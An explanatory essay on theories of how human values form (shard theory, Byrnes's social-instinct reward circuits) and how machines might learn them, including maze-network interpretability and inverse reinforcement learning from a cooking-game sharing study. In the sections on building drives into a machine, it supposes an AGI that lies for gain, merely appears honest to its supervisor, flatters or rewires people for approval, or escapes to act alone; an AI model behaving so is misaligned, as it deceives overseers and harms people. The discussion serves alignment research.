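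In shard theory's terms, the experimenter's presence activated a habit of obeying authority, while the victim's presence activated concern for others. Obedience fell when the victim was closer or the experimenter was farther away, as the theory would suggest. But the theory doesn't provide a way to calculate the strength of each influence in advance, so Milgram could not have used it to predict whether 65% or 5% of participants would obey fully. Most psychologists already thought the experiments showed how much a situation affects behaviour.

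### Where simple rewards might lead to principles

A belief in equality is more abstract than the immediate reactions in the previous examples. Udell suggests that people form moral principles by reconciling their existing values. The girl with the marbles, for example, hates getting fewer than her friend, likes seeing her friend pleased, and wants to avoid a quarrel. The rule "share equally" satisfies all three, so she has reason to adopt it as a general policy. In Udell's view, philosophers do something similar when they test a moral theory against their intuitions about particular cases.

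Udell's suggestion could explain why Rokeach's students changed their values without any reward. The session would have exposed a poor settlement between freedom and equality and prompted a better one. The suggestion would also help explain why people who agree about marbles can disagree about foreign aid. Many rules that give the same answer in familiar cases differ in new ones, and the old values do not determine which rule to follow. But the suggestion is an outline and does not predict which settlement a given person will reach. For example, it does not explain why Rokeach's students moved towards equality when they could presumably have cared less about freedom instead.

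### Does the theory predict anything?

Shard theory rules some things out, which matters because a theory that can explain any behaviour after the fact is of little use to someone trying to build a machine. It is incompatible with people being born with many values, each with its own detector for an abstract idea. It would also be hard to defend if people gave each consideration the same weight whatever was in front of them, or if most people who understood reward circuits tried to stimulate their own.

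But many of its other claims are hard to make precise. Another alignment researcher, Fabien Roger, asked whether the theory makes any important prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning combined with supervised learning does not. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine claims that Lawrence Chan drew from the theory. One is that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and relatively little on how its brain or network is built. A dog raised in a human family does not end up with human values, which seems to count against this claim, but the dog also has different inborn rewards, so the comparison does not show whether the brain's structure or the rewards make the difference.

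Udell points out that shard theory does not explain well why people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. If crude inborn circuits assign all the credit and blame, a person's greater understanding should not help those circuits do it. Udell suggests that people may learn to direct their own learning by choosing what to think about, but admits that this is underexplained. He calls shard theory a research programme and writes that it will probably not work out.

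### Is it a blank slate?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory revives the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. He reasons that if everyone starts with the same few rewards and a random cortex, differences in values should come mostly from upbringing, but twin studies find substantial genetic influence. He adds that brain scans show genetic effects on the structure of the whole brain, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, when the theory implies it should fall. He also thinks the argument about death would wrongly rule out the evolution of spines, since genes have no access to a finished spine either.

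Pope replied that he expects genes to account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He thinks the theory describes how genes influence traits and does not predict any particular heritability. Genes build a spine through a sequence of steps that is much the same in everyone, whereas a concept that a child picks up from conversation has no fixed place in that sequence. This comparison seems to me weak evidence either way, since a brain also develops in fixed steps until learning takes over.

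Byrnes made the related point about the brain scans that genes can set the large-scale wiring of the cortex and still leave the detail to learning, just as engineers fix how the layers of an image-recognition network connect before training it.

Byrnes also offered an explanation for the rise in heritability. Suppose Alice was born with feelings that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but has a sheltered childhood and never hears them. As an adult, she meets more people, reads more, and comes across those ideas, which appeal to her. Her genes then predict her politics better at forty than at ten. Byrnes conceded that he did not know what sort of inborn reward could have this effect.

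These replies deal with most of the heritability evidence, but Miller's answer to them is harder to dismiss. He objects less to shard theory's claim about how the brain gets wired than to what he sees as its neglect of what feelings are for. Researchers who called jealousy "learned", for example, overlooked the differences between jealousy over sex and jealousy over resources. Pope and Turner say little about which inborn rewards people have or why evolution supplied them, though anyone who wanted to rebuild the process would need a list of those rewards.

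### Plans, conversation and culture

The essay *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* compares shard theory with research on the brain and concludes that it describes only part of human learning. For example, reward-based habits draw a person's attention to a juice box in the office fridge, but she may leave it alone because she remembers that it belongs to a colleague who would be upset to find it gone. The essay argues that a theory of values has to include this conscious, top-down control. Much of what goes into such decisions is learned by watching and listening to other people, without being rewarded oneself.

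Shard theorists do include planning in their account, and can say that concern for the colleague is another shard. They can also say that imitation and conversation shape the world model, which the shards then use. But the more they attribute to the world model, the less the rewards explain. Two people with similar inborn rewards may live by different principles mainly because they heard different arguments.

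Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, takes this further. He proposes that human values are mainly concepts, such as "justice" or "loyalty", that people learn through language and associate with other concepts and with good or bad feelings. People learn these concepts by prediction, much as a language model learns from text. The concepts guide people when they reason about what to do and when they copy behaviour that others approve of. Inborn reward strongly governs people who are hungry or cold, but once their basic needs are met, it leaves them a great deal of freedom, and culture largely determines how they use it.

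Millidge's account explains well why people change their values after a conversation or a book, and why values differ between societies. It has more trouble explaining why the 19-month-olds gave fruit to a stranger, since they could hardly have discussed generosity. It also has trouble with prison inmates with psychopathic traits, who have moral concepts but are not moved enough by them. Millidge can answer that the link between concept and feeling is weak in these inmates. If so, that link matters a great deal, and values may be more closely tied to inborn reward than he suggests. He describes his account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

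An engineer who accepted shard theory would concentrate on which rewards a machine receives and when, while one who agreed with Millidge would pay more attention to what it reads and whom it imitates.

### Looking for shards in a trained network

Artificial networks are easier to test than brains because researchers can inspect and alter every part of them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that another team had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network had 3.5 million adjustable numbers and received a reward only when the mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, so the network might have learned to seek the cheese, the corner, or some mixture of the two.

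The researchers then put the cheese elsewhere and ran about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It sometimes took one and sometimes the other. Using three distances, they could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Even after they allowed for the number of steps to the cheese, which is all that should affect a simple reward-maximiser, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line.

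Turner, who supervised the project, had used shard theory to predict this effect before the work began, so the theory did more than explain a known result. The team also expected the mouse to favour cheese less when it had to choose far from the corner, because that situation was less like its training. Once they took other distances into account, they found the opposite and could not fully explain it. The network's design might also explain the effect of straight-line distance. This type of network combines neighbouring parts of an image first, which could make visual closeness matter whatever the history of rewards.

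Mini and colleagues also found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that together cover the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, which changed the mouse's most likely move at the choice point in 40% of cases. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in only 11%. By raising a single number out of 32,768, they could often send the mouse to a spot they chose. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find.

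*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* followed up by placing the same mouse in a maze without inner walls. The cheese strongly affected the mouse's movements nearby and hardly affected them further away, as one would expect of a contextual influence. A simple test could detect the cheese in nearly every layer of the network with perfect accuracy, although the study had predicted that the later layers would stop representing it when the mouse was far away. The network therefore represented distant cheese but mostly did not act on it. The study also notes that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to say which parts of a network belong to one, which makes it hard for any experiment to show that a shard is absent.

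More recently, a researcher looked for goals in a different small agent, in a simple open-ended world. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports that the researcher found reflexes tied to particular goals and could partly redirect them, but found no general goal-directed reasoning. The agent resembles the baby at the stage when she grabs any pouch in front of her. Neither the maze network nor this agent provides evidence about the later stages, in which she makes plans and settles conflicts between the things she wants.

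Language models that write out their reasoning before acting might allow such a test, because researchers can see some of how a model weighs its options. In a discussion of *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant asked whether the theory is meant to describe only an intermediate stage. One of Chan's nine claims is that the shards best at planning eventually take control. An agent controlled by those shards might pursue a few goals consistently in every situation, and its behaviour would then look much less like a collection of contextual influences.

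## Which inborn drives make people care about others, and could a machine be given them?

Shard theory doesn't specify which rewards people are born with, and anyone who wanted to rebuild human values would need to know them. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has spent years trying to work out which ones make people care about each other. He hopes programmers can give a machine something similar.

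Byrnes has in mind a machine that does not exist. He calls it brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do) that learns the way the human brain does. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026) distinguishes it from today's language models and explains that it would have an explicit reward function. Byrnes thinks choosing that function is the programmers' best opportunity to make the machine kind.

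### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and takes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts life knowing nothing about the world, as shard theory also assumes, and builds its concepts from experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain. It contains evolved rules, such as one that makes eating rewarding when the body is short of energy.

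Rewards from the Steering Subsystem train the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a squirrel and a person can have similar Learning Subsystems and still want very different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's brainstem rewards winning other people's respect.

Recent maps of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use, fit this division. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, note that the cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons but repeat much the same cell types, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many more types. They suggest that learning machinery can grow by copying one basic unit, while each inborn rule needs its own hardware. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so their interpretation is not an independent check on his. The variety of cell types also does not show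 how many of them have anything to do with values, since the brainstem has other complex jobs, such as coordinating the dozens of muscles used in swallowing with the rhythm of breathing.

### How can an inborn circuit recognise an insult?

Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies Tom is stupid, and Tom feels stung. He learned everything he needed to understand the remark, including who Rita is and how sarcasm works. Byrnes compares such knowledge to a large table of unlabelled entries, in which pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with a certain confidence. If the sting comes from an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus, that circuit must somehow react to the right pattern, although Tom's genes could not have specified which neurons would store it. Byrnes calls this the symbol-grounding problem. He explains in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that learning alone does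 not solve it, because a learning process needs a signal that shows when its answer is right.

Fear of spiders is an easier case. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to small scuttling shapes by setting off alarm and pulling the person's attention to the spider. A predictor elsewhere in the brain then learns which of her thoughts go with alarm. If she had kept daydreaming about a concert instead of attending to the spider, she might have learned to fear concerts. Once she has learned to fear spiders, she feels alarm when a friend tells her there is one behind her, even though the detector hasn't responded to anything.

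For people, Byrnes proposes a longer chain in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024):

1. Detectors in Tom's brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about another person". Predictors learn to switch on the same signal when he only thinks about Rita.
2. Throughout his life, another predictor has been learning to match the way his cortex represents his own feelings to the actual state of his body. When he feels tense, it predicts tension and turns out to be right. In effect, this gives the cortex's pattern for "tense" a label that the hypothalamus can use.
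3. When the person signal comes on, Tom's attention leaves his own body for a fraction of a second. The part of his cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits the rest of his thought. Since he is thinking about Rita and she looks contemptuous, it represents displeasure.
4. The predictor responds to this pattern just as it would if the displeasure were his. Because the person signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the displeasure as Rita's and can react to it.

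The predictor has to stop learning during the third and fourth steps. Otherwise it would learn that Tom's own body is fine when Rita is displeased, and it would gradually stop responding to her.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is quicker than what people usually mean by empathy, and it need not lead to kindness, since envy and gloating also require noticing how someone else feels. It conveys only feelings, so the hypothalamus can respond to Rita's displeasure but not to the fact that she is looking at a saxophone. Tom's inborn circuits therefore react to the displeasure of someone who matters to him, not to the insult itself.

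### Four kinds of social reward

Whether Rita's displeasure hurts depends on two further things, which are whether Tom regards her as a friend or an enemy and how much is at stake when he deals with her. Byrnes draws wiring diagrams and does not give an equation, but the simplest version would be

$$r = a \times f \times p$$

Here $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and $a$ is how important the encounter feels, from 0 to 1. Byrnes links $a$ to physical arousal, such as a quickened pulse. Suppose Tom likes his boss and his neighbour equally ($f = 0.5$) and both frown at him ($p = -0.8$). If the encounter with his boss feels important ($a = 0.9$) and the one with his neighbour much less so ($a = 0.2$), the boss's frown gives him a reward of −0.36 and the neighbour's −0.08. The same frown from a rival ($f = -0.5$) who matters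 as much as the boss gives +0.36, so Tom enjoys it.

*Social drives 1* (2025) splits the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | **Sympathy Reward**: you feel relieved when a friend finds her lost dog | **Approval Reward**: you glow when your father laughs at your joke |
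| Enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward**: you enjoy seeing a rival miss a penalty | **Provocation Reward**: you enjoy teasing a rival until he loses his temper |

In Byrnes's account, one circuit could produce both compassion and the wish to be liked because people react most strongly to others when they make eye contact or hear someone call their name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about them. They therefore learn to seek not only another person's pleasure in general but also that person's pleasure at seeing them. How much they want someone's admiration also depends on how important that person is to them. Byrnes's nine-year-old son, for example, works hard to make his parents laugh but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

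People can also get these rewards by thinking. A woman who realises an hour later, when she is alone, that her boss's puzzling remark was a compliment still feels pleased. This would help explain why the girl with the marbles goes on sharing after her father's praise stops. Byrnes thinks desires fade unless rewards continue to support them, and she would still be rewarded by her friend's smile and by the thought of how proud her father would be. Sympathy Reward also fits the 19-month-olds who gave fruit to a stranger reaching for it. It is less clear why gifts made three-year-olds less willing to share later.

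The circuit would also cause harm. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to witness, and people can stop the unpleasantness by helping her, but also by looking away, deciding that she is really all right, or coming to see her as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes explains slave owners' indifference to the people they enslaved this way. He thinks the puzzle is why anyone pays attention to suffering at all. He partly credits Approval Reward, because people like to think of themselves as compassionate. Love and anxiety may also hold their attention.

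### How much of this have neuroscientists measured?

Byrnes considers the two-part brain and the trained predictors well established, and is fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He describes the reward circuit based on them as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would signal "I am thinking about another person" or "this is a friend".

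The best evidence that the hypothalamus contains some kind of inborn social drive comes from mice. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been apart, the more time they spent together, much as an animal eats more the longer it has gone without food. An hour of company was enough to make up for five days alone. One group of hypothalamic neurons was active when a mouse was alone, and another became active when her sister returned.

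The researchers then used light to control the "alone" neurons. Switching these neurons on made mice seek company even when they had been living with others, and switching them off made isolated mice less sociable when they were reunited with other mice. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light switched the neurons on, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. All six strains of mice sought more company after isolation, but some much more than others. This supports the idea that genes can influence social behaviour by setting the strength of a drive.

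The need for company differs from compassion and the wish for approval, and Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit. He had guessed that his person signal, which should respond to any member of the species, would be found in roughly the area where Liu and colleagues found these neurons. But the neurons that responded to reunion are probably not what he was looking for, because they were highly specific to reunion, and his signal should also respond to strangers and pups.

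Rats come closer to showing compassion. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. He concedes that a much simpler mechanism might explain this, such as an inborn liking for the squeak of a happy rat.

The human evidence is mixed. Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. Earlier experiments on cats suggested otherwise. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, Jules Masserman found that cats reacted mechanically when he stimulated the hypothalamus and stopped as soon as the current did. Some kept lapping milk during the stimulation, and cats still showed emotional behaviour after he removed the hypothalamus. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization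 of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors*, a review, considers the hypothalamus and brainstem ruled out as the source of emotional experience and looks to the forebrain instead. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin in Female Borderline Personality Disorder*, brain scans of people feeling shame or guilt also mostly show activity in the cortex.

Byrnes's theory is consistent with most of this evidence. Tom's cortex has to represent Rita's displeasure before his hypothalamus can react to it, and ordinary brain scans are poor at picking out tiny clusters of neurons. Masserman's cats still had a brainstem, which is also part of the Steering Subsystem. But if the theory also predicts activity in the cortex, finding that activity does not help to confirm it.

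Psychologists have found some independent support for Approval Reward. Daniel Sznycer and his colleagues found that Japanese participants' pride in an achievement closely followed how highly people in Japan and other countries valued it, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara. In an article by Andrea Estrada, Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward" for acts that make others value us. These findings support a close link between pride and expected approval, but they don't show that an inborn circuit creates that link.

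Byrnes suggests looking for the circuit by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its connections, and testing each target in turn. His account also predicts that people with a weak arousal response, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to want admiration more than they feel compassion, because only strong cues like eye contact trigger that response. He has not tested this prediction.

### Building the drives into a machine

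In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a team has already built a brain-like AGI and asks him what reward function to give it. The machine is intelligent but callous, and lies whenever lying benefits it. Other teams are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to halt such work have failed. He wants to give it modified versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

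Neither Sympathy Reward nor Approval Reward would be enough alone. A machine with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximize people's pleasure, and might strap them down and keep them on heroin drips. Adding Approval Reward should prevent this, because people who care what others think of them come to take pride in following norms and respecting others' wishes. But a machine with only Approval Reward might flatter people, or alter their brains to make them admire it more.

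Byrnes would leave out both hostile rewards, and could do so by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The machine could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. He also sees no use for the drive to make others afraid, or for loneliness and play. But in his circuit, people recognise a feeling in others by using what they have learned from having it themselves, so a machine that had never felt spite might not recognise it in someone else. He suggests that it may therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

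The first of the design's three ingredients is a set of concepts of human emotions that the machine's reward function can identify. The machine could have emotions itself and learn the labels from them, as Tom did. Or it could watch a great deal of video and form its own concepts of how people feel, which programmers would then find inside the network and label. Byrnes leans towards the second approach. A full account of how human emotions work would make either approach easier, but nobody has one.

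The machine then has to apply these concepts when it meets or thinks about people. Byrnes would copy the human arrangement by giving it detectors for faces and speech, which engineers already know how to build, and rewarding it for paying attention to people. He would tune the detectors to people, not animals, and let animals benefit to the extent that people want them to. He adds that people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, which would do little to help farm animals.

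Finally, thoughts about people have to produce the rewards. Watching video could provide Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires live conversation with people who can judge the machine. For example, a person might set it a problem and say "great!" when it finds the answer. Developers could choose whose approval counts by having software recognise particular faces. Byrnes points out that parents don't have this control over whom their teenagers admire.

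### Taking pride in honesty

Choosing whom a machine admires does not determine what it will do to please them. Byrnes illustrates this with Bob, who could become a proud wine connoisseur in two ways. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their good opinion. On the "desire-first" route, he already loves the taste of wine, comes to admire others who love it too, and then takes pride in being someone they would admire.

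Byrnes doubts that the person-first route is a reliable way to make a machine honest. Suppose the machine wants the approval of a supervisor called Hugh. Hugh will sometimes approve because the machine was honest, and sometimes because it only looked honest. These cases have Hugh's approval in common, but not honesty. Byrnes also expects the machine to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how it comes across.

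Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a desire, and proposes making the machine dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It would then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. He thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way. This leaves a gap, because someone can love understanding things and still mislead other people. Byrnes suggests that thoughts affect one another, so that a person's own excitement about an idea carries over into how he imagines others will receive it. He is unsure how this works, and his main evidence is his own temperament. He also calls the route "crazy and convoluted" and says he would never have thought of it without the human example.

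He would ask this machine to study the danger from other, less scrupulous AI systems and tell people frankly what their options were. This is his favourite plan, although he writes that he hates it and expects it to fail. The machine might have no good answer, or people might not believe the answer it gave. The training might also produce a machine that tells people what they want to hear, or one that escapes to deal with the problem itself.

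### How a kind machine could go wrong

Even if engineers could install both drives, the machine might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human detectors for faces and voices reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria. People disagree about cases in between, such as bees, and may change their minds after reading an essay. Tuning the machine's detectors to people would help at the start, but the machine would still have the incentive that leads humans to dehumanise each other, because it too would have an easier time if it stopped seeing a suffering person as a person.

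Byrnes sets out two further worries as arguments between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks people are decent mainly because others might catch them misbehaving. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A machine much cleverer than everyone around it could be certain that nobody would find out, so it would never picture being caught.

The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of observers who cannot catch them, such as a cartoon character. Byrnes dislikes lying even when the other person would not much mind, but he is willing to annoy someone by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. He therefore fears failing to be an honest person, whether or not he has an audience. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's opinion stayed sane and humble through three decades of power in Singapore.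 That example is weak, since Lee's government held political opponents without trial and he still had to win elections. Byrnes concludes that some scruples can survive a great difference in power, but only if the right kind of pride supports them.

The pessimist also worries that a machine's desire for certain outcomes will slowly override its scruples about methods. A machine that wants everyone to feel blissful, and also wants to respect social norms, could shift the norms a little each year, without breaking any, until people welcomed the heroin drip. The optimist answers that a machine with scruples would notice what it was doing and disapprove, because scruples can apply to long-term effects too. Human culture drifts with no one in charge, but a single very capable machine could plan to prevent such drift.

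The optimist also argues that an overwhelmingly strong Sympathy Reward would make the machine pursue bliss regardless of anything else, while a negligible one would have no effect. Some settings in between should therefore let the reward influence the machine without overriding everything else. Byrnes accepts this, but nobody knows what those settings are. The argument also doesn't show that a balance that holds in the laboratory would still hold after the machine has learned much more.

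### Whether to keep teaching, and whether to lock values in

Byrnes has struggled with two dilemmas that apply to nearly any machine with learned values. One concerns the labels that train its gut reactions. Suppose people label its statements as honest or dishonest, and it develops a negative reaction to the dishonest ones. If they keep labeling indefinitely, it will eventually make statements they cannot judge, and they will reward it for sounding honest. If they stop, its reactions will stay the same while its understanding of the world changes, until they no longer track dishonesty.

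Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to recognise by sight whatever large object is near it, usually its mother, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that the predictor that learns this stops learning once the period ends. A gosling that has learned to recognise its mother therefore won't later confuse her with something else, but one that saw a boot during those hours will keep following the boot.

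The other dilemma is whether to fix some values permanently, such as the belief that torture is wrong. Without fixed values, developers cannot be sure what goals the machine will have after it has learned and thought much more. But fixing values prevents the machine from improving morally, and a fixed rule may fail in circumstances its makers never imagined. For example, a machine built in 1800 with fixed views on property might have classed aeroplanes flying over private land as trespassing.

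Byrnes kept rejecting every plan because of one side or the other of these dilemmas. He now thinks this was a mistake, because human societies face both dilemmas too. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating the machine's reactions and leave its values open to change, as people do with each other. He would rely on the machine to look ahead and protect what it cares about. That helps only if it already cares about the right things, because a machine with bad values would protect those just as carefully.

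### Does it need a body, a culture and a childhood?

Byrnes warns against assuming that human drives would have the same effects in a machine. So far, those drives have operated only in human bodies, within human cultures and at human speed.

The body matters to Byrnes's circuit because people learn to label feelings from changes in their own pulse, breathing and muscles. A machine without a body would need simulated versions of these, or labels from its programmers. Byrnes does not know whether the desire-first route would work in a machine that had no feelings like ours. Some drives may depend on the body even more directly. Liu and colleagues found that mice need touch to satisfy their drive for company, so a machine with a similar drive would need some other signal that it was no longer alone.

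The Approval Reward drive makes people want to please those they admire, but culture largely determines what will please them. The same drive could therefore motivate both the generous offers of Lamalera's whale hunters and the low offers of the Machiguenga. A machine with this drive would take its standards from the people its makers had chosen for it to admire, and from whatever it read and watched.

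The pace of learning may be the hardest part to copy. A child spends years among adults who are stronger than she is and who often catch her lies. By the time she can deceive them reliably, she may have come to value honesty. Byrnes expects his machine to think perhaps a hundred times faster than a person. It could become a skilled deceiver after far fewer conversations and corrections than a child has. Developers could slow it down or train it in stages, but rival teams that did not would get ahead.

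### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would reproduce these drives without requiring anyone to understand how they work. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy would have that person's drives, including any spite and vanity, along with the values built on them over a lifetime and the ability to go on revising those values.

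Byrnes takes the idea seriously but does not think it would help in the situation he describes, in which brain-like AGI arrives before the necessary scanning technology. The machine would have to invent that technology within a couple of years at most, perhaps as injectable devices that could record trillions of connections inside a living brain. Even with a complete scan, getting the copy to run without lasting changes to the person's character would take time. And a copy that ran much faster than its original, or had far more power, would raise the same question of whether people stay decent when nobody can hold them to account.

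He would prefer people to develop brain scanning before brain-like AGI. In 2024 he thought researchers could have a complete wiring diagram of a mouse's brain within years, and with enough funding might produce a human one before anyone built AGI. Such a diagram would also make his theory much easier to test, because researchers could see which neurons the brainstem's face detectors connect to.

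## Can a machine infer values by watching what people do?

Byrnes would need to know how the brain rewards kindness before he could copy that mechanism. Other researchers try to skip that step by having a machine infer people's values from their behaviour. The main technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

The rule that turns a learner's scores into a chance of sharing also works in reverse. Suppose an observer sees a girl share her marbles on 73 occasions out of 100, and assumes that she chooses each option $a$ with probability

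$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{R(b)}}$$

where $R(a)$ is how rewarding she finds it. Dividing the probability of sharing by the probability of keeping gives $e^{R(\text{share})-R(\text{keep})} = 73/27$, or about 2.7. Sharing must therefore be worth about 1 more to her than keeping.

Under an assumption researchers call noisy rationality, people mostly choose what they value most but sometimes make random mistakes, and they make fewer when the difference between the options is large. If the assumption didn't allow for mistakes, seeing the girl keep a single marble would disprove the idea that she prefers to share.

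The assumption works badly when people repeatedly make the same mistake. If a man who wants to lose weight still eats cake nine times out of ten, the formula values eating cake above not eating it by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and further observations make the observer more confident in that mistaken ranking. The three-year-olds who kept pointing at the tray they did not want would mislead the observer in the same way.

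### Learning generosity from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington, is the largest test of this approach on a moral behaviour. The researchers wanted a machine to pick up a community's values by observing it, as a child does. Two of them, Barragan and Meltzoff, had run the experiment in which infants gave fruit to a stranger.

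They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player controlled a chef in one half of a kitchen and had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove. The chef in the other half had much further to walk and kept calling for help. The player could leave an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time away from making soup. The players did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

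Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Individuals differed far more than the groups did. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Gender was also related to sharing, and women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, so groups matched by gender might have shown a larger or smaller gap.

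In the second round, players switched to the harder side, where half played with a program that gave them onions and half with one that never did. Those who had received help shared significantly more in the third round, while the others shared about as much as before. Since a minute of help was enough to change how much people shared, the first round may have measured something less stable than a value.

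The researchers trained their agents on first-round data only. They extracted 2,958 trips, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it down, and 476 of these ended at the bridge. They described every moment of a trip with 18 numbers, such as the chef's position relative to the stove and whether an onion was on the bridge. The learning then went as follows:

1. Start with a small neural network that turns the 18 numbers into a reward. At first its rewards are arbitrary.
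2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent to earn as much of this reward as it can.
3. Compare how often the agent and the human players reach each situation.
4. Adjust the network so that it gives more reward for situations that people reach more often than the agent does, and less for those they reach less often. Then return to step 2.

Once the agent reaches each situation about as often as the people do, the network contains a reward function that would lead an agent to behave like the players. The researchers did this separately for each group. If having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players.

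Each of these agents learned how much people share and also acquired a motive to share, because it was trained to maximise the reward function it had inferred.

### From onions to money

Merely copying the players' movements would not work in a new kitchen. Oliveira and colleagues tested the learned reward functions in six new layouts without further training. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. They compared the average reward along a route to the bridge with the average along a route to the pot. In all six layouts, the reward function learned from Latino players favoured sharing more strongly than the one learned from White players.

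They also tried a task with no kitchen at all. An agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2. Both have to pay expenses of 1 or 2 units every turn, and both receive occasional wages, with the first agent earning much more. On each of 100 turns, the first agent either keeps its money or gives away 1 unit. If $X$ is its own balance and $Y$ is the other agent's, its reward each turn is

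$$r = [X>0] + w\,[Y>0] - [X=0]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ is 0.27 or 0.08, carried over from the cooking game. After 100,000 practice runs, the agent with the Latino players' weight gave more often than the agent with the White players' weight. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it may seem, because the researchers linked the two tasks by hand, deciding that "the other chef has an onion" should become "the other agent has the resource". Under that mapping, one agent earned more than three times as much as the other for keeping its neighbour solvent, so its larger donations are unsurprising. Nobody asked Latino and White people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the agents' behaviour matches theirs. Values inferred from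 one game may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. Oliveira and colleagues point out that Maasai men play a trust game differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

The study also covered only two groups and one behaviour, and players lost no money by helping. The researchers warn that a machine could pick up a community's prejudices in the same way as its generosity. They suggest filtering what it learns, but someone has to choose the filter, and they can't determine the right one just by observing the community.

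### How would a machine know that an onion is like a coin?

A machine that grouped things as people do might make the link between onions and money without help. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether such grouping makes values easier to learn. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another.

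A simple learner then chose among ten of these actions at a time and received the human rating of its choice as a reward. It used similarity scores from a language model to guess how people would rate actions it had not tried. For example, a learner that loses points for stealing sweets should guess that people would object to other thefts too. After the learner had practised on 25 of the actions, the researchers tested it on the other 25.

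Learners whose similarity scores were closer to people's chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, both during practice and on the new actions. The pattern also held for qualities such as fairness and honesty, but human-like scores did not clearly help predict how difficult people would find a new action. Misjudging how similar new actions were to familiar ones did more harm than misjudging how similar familiar actions were to each other. The step from onions to money depends on the first kind of judgment, because the learner has to see a new situation as similar to an old one.

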